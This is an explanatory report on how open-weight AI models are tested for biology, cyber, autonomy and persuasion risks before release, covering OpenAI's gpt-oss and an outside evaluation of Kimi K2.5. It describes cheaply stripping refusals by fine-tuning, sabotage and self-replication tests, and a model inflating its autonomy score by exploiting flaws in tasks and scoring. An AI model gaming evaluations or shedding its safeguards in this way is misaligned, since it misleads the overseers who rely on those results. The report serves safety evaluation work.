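# Testing open-weight AI models before release: who does which part, and what it costs

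## What is tested before release, by whom, and what the costs consist of

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are numbers set during training that determine the model's output. OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China have published the weights of large language models. Users can reach closed models only through a website or a paid online connection (an API) that the developer controls.

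Some AI models may be good enough at biology or programming to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers, government institutes, non-profits, university teams and contractors may therefore test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. This is called pre-deployment evaluation, and anyone who does it is called an evaluator. The deadline for testing an open-weight model is the day the developer releases the weights, even if it sold online access weeks earlier. Testing requires computing and the time of scarce specialists, and its cost depends a good deal on how the evaluators divide the work.

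### What publishing the weights changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. When the paper was written, the model had over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could withdraw its own copy but could not retrieve the copies others had downloaded.

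A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse and shut accounts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer that has released the weights can also no longer observe how people use the model or trace a harmful use back to its source. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself.

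Safeguards also weaken when a model's weights are released. Some are separate programs, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and a person who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Developers build others into the weights by training the model to decline dangerous requests, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can easily undo this. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed protections meant to withstand such tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences that other teams have attacked withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and even thousands of steps may take only minutes.

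How much it matters that safeguards can be stripped depends on who is likely to try. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive, and the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models need so much computing to run and retrain that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But other users' lack of skill offers little protection, since one capable team can strip a model and publish the result for everyone to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that users can also accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard evaluations often miss the change.

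Testing only the released model is too narrow. Evaluators also need a refusal-removed version, which no longer declines dangerous requests, because a refusal is scored as a failure and hides what the model can do. They can go further with worst-case fine-tuning, in which they train the model on biology or hacking material, for example, to estimate the most harm an attacker could do with the weights.

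Tse and colleagues treat this kind of testing as a necessary step before open release. They say ordinary tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, while simulated attacks on the weights give a tighter upper bound. "Upper bound" is probably too strong a term, because the tester has tried only some attacks and an attacker with better data may do better. Casper and colleagues explain that testers can't try every fine-tuning attack, because attacks vary in training data, learning rate, number of steps and algorithm, and an exhaustive search would take too much computing. They also describe a model that knew little about biological threats, because its developers had filtered its training data, but could answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. An evaluator who tests such a model without search tools will underestimate what it can do.

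Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of leading open-weight models and knew of only one model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Expense may partly explain why such tests are rarely reported, since each altered version has to be tested again.

Comparison models add to the testing work. A release decision depends on how much the new model adds to what people can already get, so an evaluator has to run the same tests on existing open and closed models. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal if the new model only matches abilities that are easy to get elsewhere. The same reasoning can also save money. They would reserve the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and accept simplified evaluation for those well below it.

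### Four hazard domains

Evaluators sort possible harms into hazard domains, each with its own tests and specialists. The four relevant here are cyber, autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

**CBRN.** Biology has the best-known tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes one from the non-profit SecureBio that gives the model 322 laboratory scenarios. Virologists with doctoral-level training wrote the questions, which test the practical know-how needed in a virology laboratory. A computer can run such a test repeatedly and cheaply, but it poorly reflects a months-long project in which a person keeps returning to the model for help after failed attempts. So evaluators also have experts probe the model by hand (red-teaming), and sometimes run an uplift trial, which compares people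 who have the model's help with people who do not. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang recounts, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. The trial measured only knowledge, and Zhang warns that such results depend on the participants, the tasks and the time allowed.

**Cyber.** In a typical test, the model tries to break into a cyber range, a simulated computer network, using ordinary hacking tools. This is an agentic task, meaning the model acts over many steps, and the result depends heavily on how much computing the evaluator allows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber range test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes)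 improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. This illustrates a remark by the machine-learning professor David Krueger, quoted by Zhang, that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Choosing the number of attempts is similarly difficult. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a low success rate, but that may be enough for an attacker who can try a hundred times. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better represent the attacker a developer has in mind, and most developers' safety policies describe the attacker too vaguely to answer this. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success alongside the success rate.

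**Autonomy** tests measure how long a task a model can complete unaided. METR, a non-profit evaluator, gives models a fixed set of tasks and estimates a time horizon, which is the task length at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human typically takes. If the chosen reliability is 50%, a two-hour horizon means that the model should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Someone also has to check how the model succeeded. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

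It is less clear that open release increases the risk of loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open weights amplify because they find no substantial evidence for including it. They would add it if such evidence appeared.

**Persuasion.** In a typical test, human participants discuss a disputed question with the model, and testers compare their opinions before and after, ideally against a control group. Tse and colleagues include large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation among the areas in which a model can cross an unacceptable line. Open weights can make a manipulation campaign harder to detect, because users can remove the markers that identify text or images as machine-made. Persuasion tests are hard to budget for because software can grade an attempt to break into a computer system, but measuring a change in people's opinions cannot easily be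 done without human participants.

### Who tests, and what each can bring

The developer knows the model best. Its staff can examine versions from earlier in training, alter the model on the company's own machines and go back to fix a problem. Outsiders have usually seen only the last version, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and that outsiders need the same access as an employee. Apollo is an evaluator taking steps towards such a role, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing seems right. The clear weakness of the developer's own testing is that the company judging whether the model should be released also wants to release it.

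Government institutes can bring classified knowledge to testing, such as which step in making a nerve agent or a pathogen is hardest. A company's staff may not know this or be allowed to know it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Kenya. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance for third-party evaluators. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a network of this kind as a way for governments to agree on methods and recognise trusted evidence. That would spare developers some repeated testing.

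Non-profits tend to specialise: METR in autonomy, SecureBio in biology, and Apollo in models that deceive their overseers. They offer some independence, but it is limited. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR itself discloses that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Contractors can supply staff and infrastructure at scale, but they have commercial ties too. The consulting firm Accenture is to place evaluators inside Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, but it already had a separate business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote businesses' use of Anthropic's AI tools. University teams can contribute subject knowledge without depending on testing contracts for income.

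Outside evaluators often lack time more than anything else. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its closed model Astra, but SecureBio got only four and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. With open-weight models, all outsiders get unlimited time and full access once the weights are public, but by then their findings can no longer stop the release.

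*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three reasons for developers to use outside assessors. Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by rerunning tests or checking whether the conclusions follow from them. They can test the same safety claim with methods they choose themselves, which the Forum calls robustness. They can also supply expertise that the developer's staff lack. A biologist hired to help design a company's tests does useful work of this third kind, but it is not an independent check.

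Outside evaluators' findings also may not be published in full. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that it has the final say on what its system cards, the reports it issues with new models, include from those findings. Some evaluators partly remedy this by publishing their own reports in full.

### Three ways of sharing the work

Evaluators can split the work **by domain**, so that one body takes biology and another takes cyber. This saves most on specialists and building tests, because nobody has to write a second set of virology questions or recruit a second team of hackers. But the results in each domain then depend on one body's competence. If the cyber evaluator sets the computing limit too low, nobody else has a result that would reveal the mistake. The Frontier Model Forum observes that agreement between independent parties using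 different methods strengthens confidence in a finding, and a split by domain rules out such agreement.

Two bodies can instead split the work **by task within a domain**. For example, both might test cyber, one with simulated networks and the other by having the model look for flaws in software. Each saves the cost of building and running the other's tasks, and the domain gets broader coverage for the money. Because the two sets of tasks draw on related abilities, a large mistake by either body has some chance of showing up. However, both bodies still need cyber specialists, so the saving on staff is smaller, and neither repeats the other's tests. The results are also hard to combine unless both tested the same version of the model with comparable tools and limits. OpenAI's playbook warns that the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work, can determine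 whether an ability appears in the test.

The cheapest arrangement is for one body to test the model and others to review the tests. The reviewers read test designs, results and records of what the model did, which takes almost no computing power. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists such reviews among the company's regular forms of outside work, alongside independent evaluations and probing by subject experts. A good reviewer can notice, for example, that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack a real system. But the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs, and that people without hands-on access will not be as good as a dedicated attack team at finding new ways to attack the model.

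Reviewers can narrow that gap by rerunning a few tests. According to the Forum, assessors do this more often than they repeat a whole set of tests, and they choose tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Reruns often reveal mistakes in the original set-up, or scores that change when someone slightly rewords the prompt. Reruns should be easier with open weights, since outsiders can test an exact copy of the model.

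A contractor can also test models on behalf of several governments. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a 2025 plan under which a developer could test a model once with the company and choose whether to share the results with the international network of institutes. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing infrastructure of their own, but it sells the alternative, which is a reason to discount the argument somewhat. Governments that rely on the same test would also all be exposed to any mistakes in it.

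### What the costs consist of

Evaluators pay for some things once and use them on many models, and they pay for others every time. Most categories contain both.

| Category | Mostly one-off | Recurring with each model |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Writing questions, constructing simulated networks, timing skilled people on the same tasks | Replacing tasks that have leaked or turned out to be faulty |
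| Computing | Setting up the systems that run the tests | Running every attempt, fine-tuning altered versions, running comparison models |
| Staff | Recruiting, training and security clearance | Elicitation, red-teaming, reading records, writing reports |
| Human participants | Designing the trial and obtaining ethical approval | Recruiting, paying and supervising people |
| Shared costs | Secure facilities and standing agreements | Hosting the model, protecting it, agreeing on scope and timetable |

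Computing costs grow fastest as testing gets deeper, because the number of runs is the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts at each and by the number of altered versions tested. Staff costs are easier to underestimate. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, requires skilled people to try out prompts, tools and settings before the real test begins. Afterwards, someone has to read the records, as METR's reviewers did with GPT-5.4. The Frontier Model Forum says that people with both elicitation skills and deep knowledge of a hazard are scarce, so even a well-funded tester may be unable to hire them at short notice.

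Most of the cost of human participants recurs with each model tested. An evaluator might reuse the control group's results from an earlier trial, since that group worked without the model being tested, but only if the tasks and the kind of participant stay the same and publicly available tools have not improved much since.

Worst-case fine-tuning requires access to the weights. Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access, but the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to protect the weights and give outsiders only the minimum access they need. Before release, either the evaluator pays for machines secure enough to hold an unpublished model, or the developer does the fine-tuning and the evaluator relies on the developer's account of how well it was done. After release, anyone can host the model, so keeping the original weights secret is no longer a cost, but copies that have been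 maliciously fine-tuned or had their refusals removed still need guarding.

Even the one-off costs recur, because test questions end up in training data, after which a model may score well from memory, and tasks that once separated strong models from weak ones become too easy. When METR enlarged its task set and changed the software that runs the tasks, it had to evaluate models again to keep the results comparable. Tse and colleagues also propose that developers retest the affected parts whenever the training data, the model's tools or the planned form of release changes materially, so a single model can incur the recurring costs more than once before its weights are published.

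## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the open-weight developers that followed

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two text-only language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) but fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a university or a small company can run it. OpenAI expected that some users might retrain it for harmful purposes, so it did this itself before release to see how dangerous the model could become. It also asked outsiders to criticise the method and published which advice it had taken.

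OpenAI judges its releases under an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which tracks three categories of risk, namely biological and chemical weapons, cyber, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each category has a level called "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the unaltered gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three categories. That left open whether an attacker could train the model to reach High, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

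### The simulated attacker

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss by playing the part of an attacker. The assumed attacker knows machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. Such an attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could add a lot of training to an existing one. For the test, the team used the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which few real attackers could match.

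The team first used reinforcement learning to make a version of the model that didn't refuse unsafe requests. In this method, the model produces many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, in this case the answers that complied. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. The team also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyber. The biology version practised using a web browser and answering public and in-house question sets, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cyber version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a weakness in a program or breaks a code to recover a hidden string of text.

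With a browser, the model could look up solutions to many of the tests online, so OpenAI compiled lists of websites to block. In biology, it also ran a classifier over the records to look for cheating, and staff read every run the classifier flagged.

OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger model, using a near-final version. Most of the figures in the model card come from the released version, so the two sets of scores differ slightly.

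To judge what gpt-oss would add, the team ran biology tests on three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and on a refusal-removed version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were added after they came out during the testing. The team did not fine-tune any of these rivals and says it lacked the capacity to do so for every one, which gives some idea of the resources this work takes, even for OpenAI. The rivals' worst-case ability is therefore probably higher than their scores suggest, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. That error is fairly safe for a release decision because it makes releasing gpt-oss look riskier than it is.

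### Biology

OpenAI's own biology tests ranged from answering written questions about creating a biological threat to finding the fault in an ordinary laboratory procedure. Most of the questions were harmless and served as proxies for skills an attacker would need.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
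| Virology troubleshooting | Explain what went wrong in a virology experiment (350 questions from SecureBio) | 40% (average) | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix the error in a published procedure (108 questions) | 42% (median); 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
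| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for unpublished procedures (52, each with three questions) | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

Fine-tuning made the largest difference on the long-form questions. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline. On laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts, even though the team had made practice material for that skill.

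Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on everything else. Its scores were closer to those of the three other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues found it about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and statistically indistinguishable from all three on the long-form questions. But on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models by a statistically significant margin, even without fine-tuning.

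SecureBio ran four tests. One was its virology test, limited to the 101 questions that need no images because gpt-oss cannot read images. Another had 70 open-ended questions that test expertise only a few specialists have. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also set longer biological design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. OpenAI's summary of all this work says that the model generally did better than DeepSeek's but was less reliable than o3 and went into less depth.

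The team also tried having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer, but this did not raise scores. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology material out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To see whether this had weakened the model, the team compared it with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been halved in the same way. The two did about equally well, and Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because it concerns the volume of biology data more than the specific hazardous documents. The team lists among the study's limitations that putting the filtered documents back might make the model more capable.

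### Cyber

The cyber training barely improved the model's performance. OpenAI kept professional-level capture-the-flag challenges out of the training set and used them for the final test. It made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported how often at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. The fine-tuned version scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI puts the fine-tuned version three percentage points behind o3.

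The company also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model completed an attack on any of them unaided. The two published accounts disagree about whether any model succeeded when OpenAI gave it hints in the form of a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues write that every model scored zero unless it had hints, while the model card reports no successes even with them. The accounts may differ because they cover different versions of the model.

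Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain persuasively. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. But the original model never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not help there. The fine-tuned version did not try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or dropped promising approaches too early. It had already had extensive training in working over many steps, and training on more hacking puzzles did not fix these habits.

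The team also tried other forms of elicitation, such as training the model on a stronger model's successful runs or having it propose several next steps and choose the best. None added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts would help more. From the scores they had, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on their own machines when searching published code for weaknesses, but hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's live network would probably attract attention.

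In cyber, the only comparison model was o3. The team reasoned that even the best released models were well below High in this domain, so there was less need to compare against other open-weight models. OpenAI's conclusion about not advancing the open-weight frontier therefore covers only biology.

### Domains that OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues say it was not close to High in that category, and that a little more training was unlikely to change this because the model had already trained on many software and research tasks. The cyber results partly support this, since extra training there did not fix the model's general weaknesses as an agent. OpenAI did test the released and refusal-removed versions for self-improvement, by having them repair real software, reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers and replicate published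 AI research. The model did no better on these tests than o3 or o4-mini.

Other hazards received less attention. The framework's first category is "Biological and Chemical", but all five tests in the table concern biology. The framework does not track radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or persuasion. A developer that tests only what its policy tracks in effect sets the scope of testing before it builds the model. That keeps costs down and makes releases comparable, but it leaves nobody responsible for the remaining hazards unless an outside evaluator takes them on. OpenAI did not report that any outside evaluator did so for this release.

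### From the scores to the decision to publish

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in biology and cyber. Fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, which suggested that it was below High too. This inference is convincing for cyber, because o3 was far from the threshold and no model could get through even the easy networks without help.

The margin was smaller in biology. METR (2025), which reviewed the fine-tuning method for OpenAI, describes o3 as close to the High threshold and notes that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. On SecureBio's four tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3. OpenAI had also recently begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Much of the case for release therefore depended on the model being poor at finding faults in laboratory procedures, the skill ProtocolQA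 tests.

Whether the models surpassed experts also depends on the baseline, and OpenAI has not published a rule for choosing one. On the tacit knowledge test, every model beat 80% of individual experts, but none beat the experts' combined answers. The baselines are not always clearly defined either. For ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card lists the same figure as a consensus score.

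OpenAI also argued that an attacker would gain little from the release of gpt-oss, because some open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests. When SecureBio did its work, however, the strongest open-weight model available was DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss outperformed it. The claim became much easier to make after Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking appeared, but OpenAI tested those two models itself. The outside evidence for this claim is therefore weaker than SecureBio's involvement might suggest.

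Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in this kind of argument. If each developer releases a model only slightly better than the last, open-weight models can reach a dangerous level without any one release looking significant. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. They leave the final judgment to a wider process that considers the likely attackers and available safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below the High threshold, and the company published the weights.

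### What the outsiders did

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has published on hacking by language models, to review its fine-tuning method. Of the three, only SecureBio is also reported to have run tests.

| Body | Work on gpt-oss | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fine-tuned the model, built and ran most tests, decided on release | Biology, cyber, self-improvement |
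| SecureBio | Reviewed the method, ran its own tests, probed the model by hand | Tests in biology only |
| METR | Reviewed the method and recommended changes | Biology and cyber |
| Daniel Kang | Reviewed the method | Not specified |

A second organisation therefore ran its own tests for biology, while outsiders checked the cyber work by reviewing it on paper. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the fine-tuning took a lot of resources and that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do it. OpenAI thought outsiders would be more productive examining its work than repeating it.

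The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and records from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini. They then had a one-hour session to question the researchers. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR describes its scope as intentionally narrow. It did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also did not consider actors with more funding than the one OpenAI had imagined, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the result.

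Within those limits, the review improved the testing. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version after an earlier version had overestimated their performance. OpenAI also followed METR's suggestion to add training material that resembled the ProtocolQA questions. It built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that cannot be found online, updated an old virology test, and began separating refusals from real failures in its results. The reviewers saw the method while OpenAI could still change it, so their advice affected the fine-tuned model as well as the write-up.

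OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It gives reasons for turning down the other three:

- One was to have the model generate several answers in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little more from it.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
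- The last was to estimate how much an attacker could gain by turning to an open-weight model whenever a closed one refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little about truly malicious ones.

The published counts are hard to reconcile. METR says it made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. If OpenAI's totals cover the same items, the five recommendations from SecureBio and Kang would have to include six highly urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some. METR also writes that OpenAI credited nine of METR's 17 as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. These discrepancies don't change the outcome, but they are a reason for caution when comparing reviews by the share of advice a developer accepted.

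OpenAI only partly met METR's most important request, which was for clear criteria for when a model counts as High and the reasons for them. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set biology thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check how OpenAI obtained its scores, but not how it concluded from them that the model was below High.

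METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its public statement to OpenAI for approval. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential.

### What the testing cost

OpenAI did not publish the cost of testing gpt-oss, either overall or for computing, staff time or payments to outsiders. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with credits for using its models, and that some decline. The company does not disclose the amounts. Payment never depends on the result.

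OpenAI states that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour of work by one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Training the smaller model took almost ten times less. OpenAI has not published a matching figure for the fine-tuning or the tests, so their share of the total computing is unknown.

The "seven-figure" sum in the paper by Wallace and colleagues is the amount they assume an attacker could spend. It is not OpenAI's testing budget, which may have been much larger or smaller. If an H100-hour costs $2, a price assumed here for illustration, the computing for the training run would have cost about $4.2 million. One million dollars would cover nearly a quarter of that, and an attacker near the top of the seven-figure range could pay for the whole run twice. That fits poorly with the assumption that this attacker lacks the computing to build such a model. The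 assumed lack of expertise is more plausible, since anyone starting from scratch also needs data, experienced staff and money for failed experiments.

Some of the work can at least be counted:

- The capture-the-flag set had more than 100 challenges. At 16 attempts each, one full pass takes at least 1,600 runs, and OpenAI tested several versions of gpt-oss as well as o3.
- Each test in the simulated networks involved 30 trials. If that applies to every network, one pass through all five takes 150 runs, before OpenAI repeats them with hints or partial solutions.
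- For ProtocolQA's human baseline, 19 scientists with doctorates answered questions. For TroubleshootingBench, experts submitted more than 100 procedures, of which OpenAI kept 52, and 12 scientists with doctorates then answered one question on each.
- The paper has five authors. They also thank colleagues by name for designing the cyber tests, running evaluations and coordinating outside feedback.

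The scientists' work is largely a one-off cost, while the runs recur with each model.

OpenAI's results also cast some doubt on its argument that outsiders could not have done this work. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser, and the special training in cyber added almost nothing. Removing refusals is fairly cheap, as the number of "uncensored" models already online suggests. An outside team with a modest budget could probably have measured most of the ability OpenAI found, although nobody could have known this before OpenAI ran its more expensive tests. A single case is also weak evidence for a general rule, since a model with less agentic training might gain far more from specialised fine-tuning.

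### The developers that followed

Few developers have done anything similar. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers tested 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. The paper, which the research organisation RAND published in May, notes that most evaluation practice was designed for closed models and overlooks risks specific to open weights. It proposes four "proportional evaluation" practices, labelled PE1 to PE4, to fill the gap. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

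RAND's summary does not name the successful family or spell out the four practices. The obvious guess is gpt-oss, because Casper and colleagues knew of no other developer that had reported hostile fine-tuning before release. The two reviews share an author, Stephen Casper, so they are not fully independent evidence about the state of the field.

Even if every developer tested its models thoroughly, most open-weight models in circulation would remain untested, because users constantly publish altered copies. Casper and colleagues observe that the platforms hosting these models struggle to identify the ones that break their rules. They see a need for shared infrastructure that can evaluate thousands of models, but tests against tampering are especially hard to run at that scale because of the computing needed for fine-tuning. This is a reason to fund testing of the original model, since evaluators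 can also learn something about its many altered copies from one good estimate of its worst case.

Beam, a recent American release, illustrates how the work of testing grows with the size of the model. Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, announced the text-only model on 5 October 2026 and published its weights on 16 October. According to Turing Post (2026), Beam has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. The larger gpt-oss model uses 5.1 billion. Computing per token rises roughly in line with the parameters in use, so the same tests, with answers of the same length, would take about four and a half times as much computing on Beam. Beam's weights alone would fill at least four 80-gigabyte processors if they were compressed as tightly as most of those in gpt-oss.

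Outsiders who first got access to Beam on 5 October had at most nine business days before the weights came out, less than half the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs, according to the AEF-1 standard. Without the weights, they also could not fine-tune the model themselves during that period. Reflection may have given evaluators earlier or deeper access in private. It probably did not have to satisfy a government reviewer, since the voluntary US review apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

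Reflection could probably have afforded extensive testing. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month on renting computing, so even $10 million of fine-tuning and testing would be less than 7% of one month's rent. It is less clear how much testing Beam needed. FutureSearch reports that it scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, a general measure of ability, against 46 for the leading open-weight model. Under the approach that Concordia AI and Z.AI propose, a model that far behind could qualify for a simplified evaluation. But because the index combines many skills, a model with a middling score can still be unusually good at virology or hacking. A developer would need to run at least the cheap automated tests in each hazard domain before deciding to skip the expensive ones.

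## Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2: outside teams testing without the developer

OpenAI could still retrain gpt-oss or postpone its release while its reviewers were commenting on the model. Most outsiders only get access to an open-weight model once everyone else can download it too. In 2026, outside teams tested two Chinese models this way, without being engaged by the developers. One team tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 across many domains. The non-profit SaferAI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 only on cyber and biology, though several other organizations tested it separately.

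### Kimi K2.5: one team, many domains

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, and *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) attempted to provide one. The team tested the model for CBRN and explosives misuse, cyber attacks, sabotage, self-replication, political censorship and bias, and willingness to help with harmful requests. They compared the results with those of two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

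On dual-use knowledge, meaning science that serves both legitimate research and weapons work, Kimi K2.5 performed about as well as the closed models but refused far fewer dangerous requests. The team concluded that it might help malicious actors create weapons. Test scores and a low refusal rate do not show that a novice would get further with the model than without it, but an uplift trial could test that directly. In cybersecurity, the model was competitive on general tasks but did not seem to match the best closed models at finding and exploiting new weaknesses on its own.

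The team also removed the model's refusals by further training, which took hundreds of dollars of computing and hours of an expert's time. The retrained model complied with nearly all the harmful requests in a standard test and lost little of its ability. The computing bill was far smaller than the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker, who also wanted to make the model better at biology and hacking. The low price makes the comparison with closed models' refusals less important, because people can avoid Kimi K2.5's refusals by spending a few hundred dollars or downloading a copy that someone else has altered. Users of a closed model would still have to find a way around its refusals.

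The findings on sabotage and self-replication are harder to interpret. A sabotage test checks whether a model can do hidden damage while appearing to do its assigned work, and a self-replication test checks whether it copies itself to another machine. The team found the levels of both concerning but saw no sign that the model had long-term malicious goals. Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control off their list of risks that open weights amplify, for lack of evidence. These results do not fully provide that evidence, because they concern how Kimi K2.5 behaves, and a closed model that behaved the same way would also be worrying.

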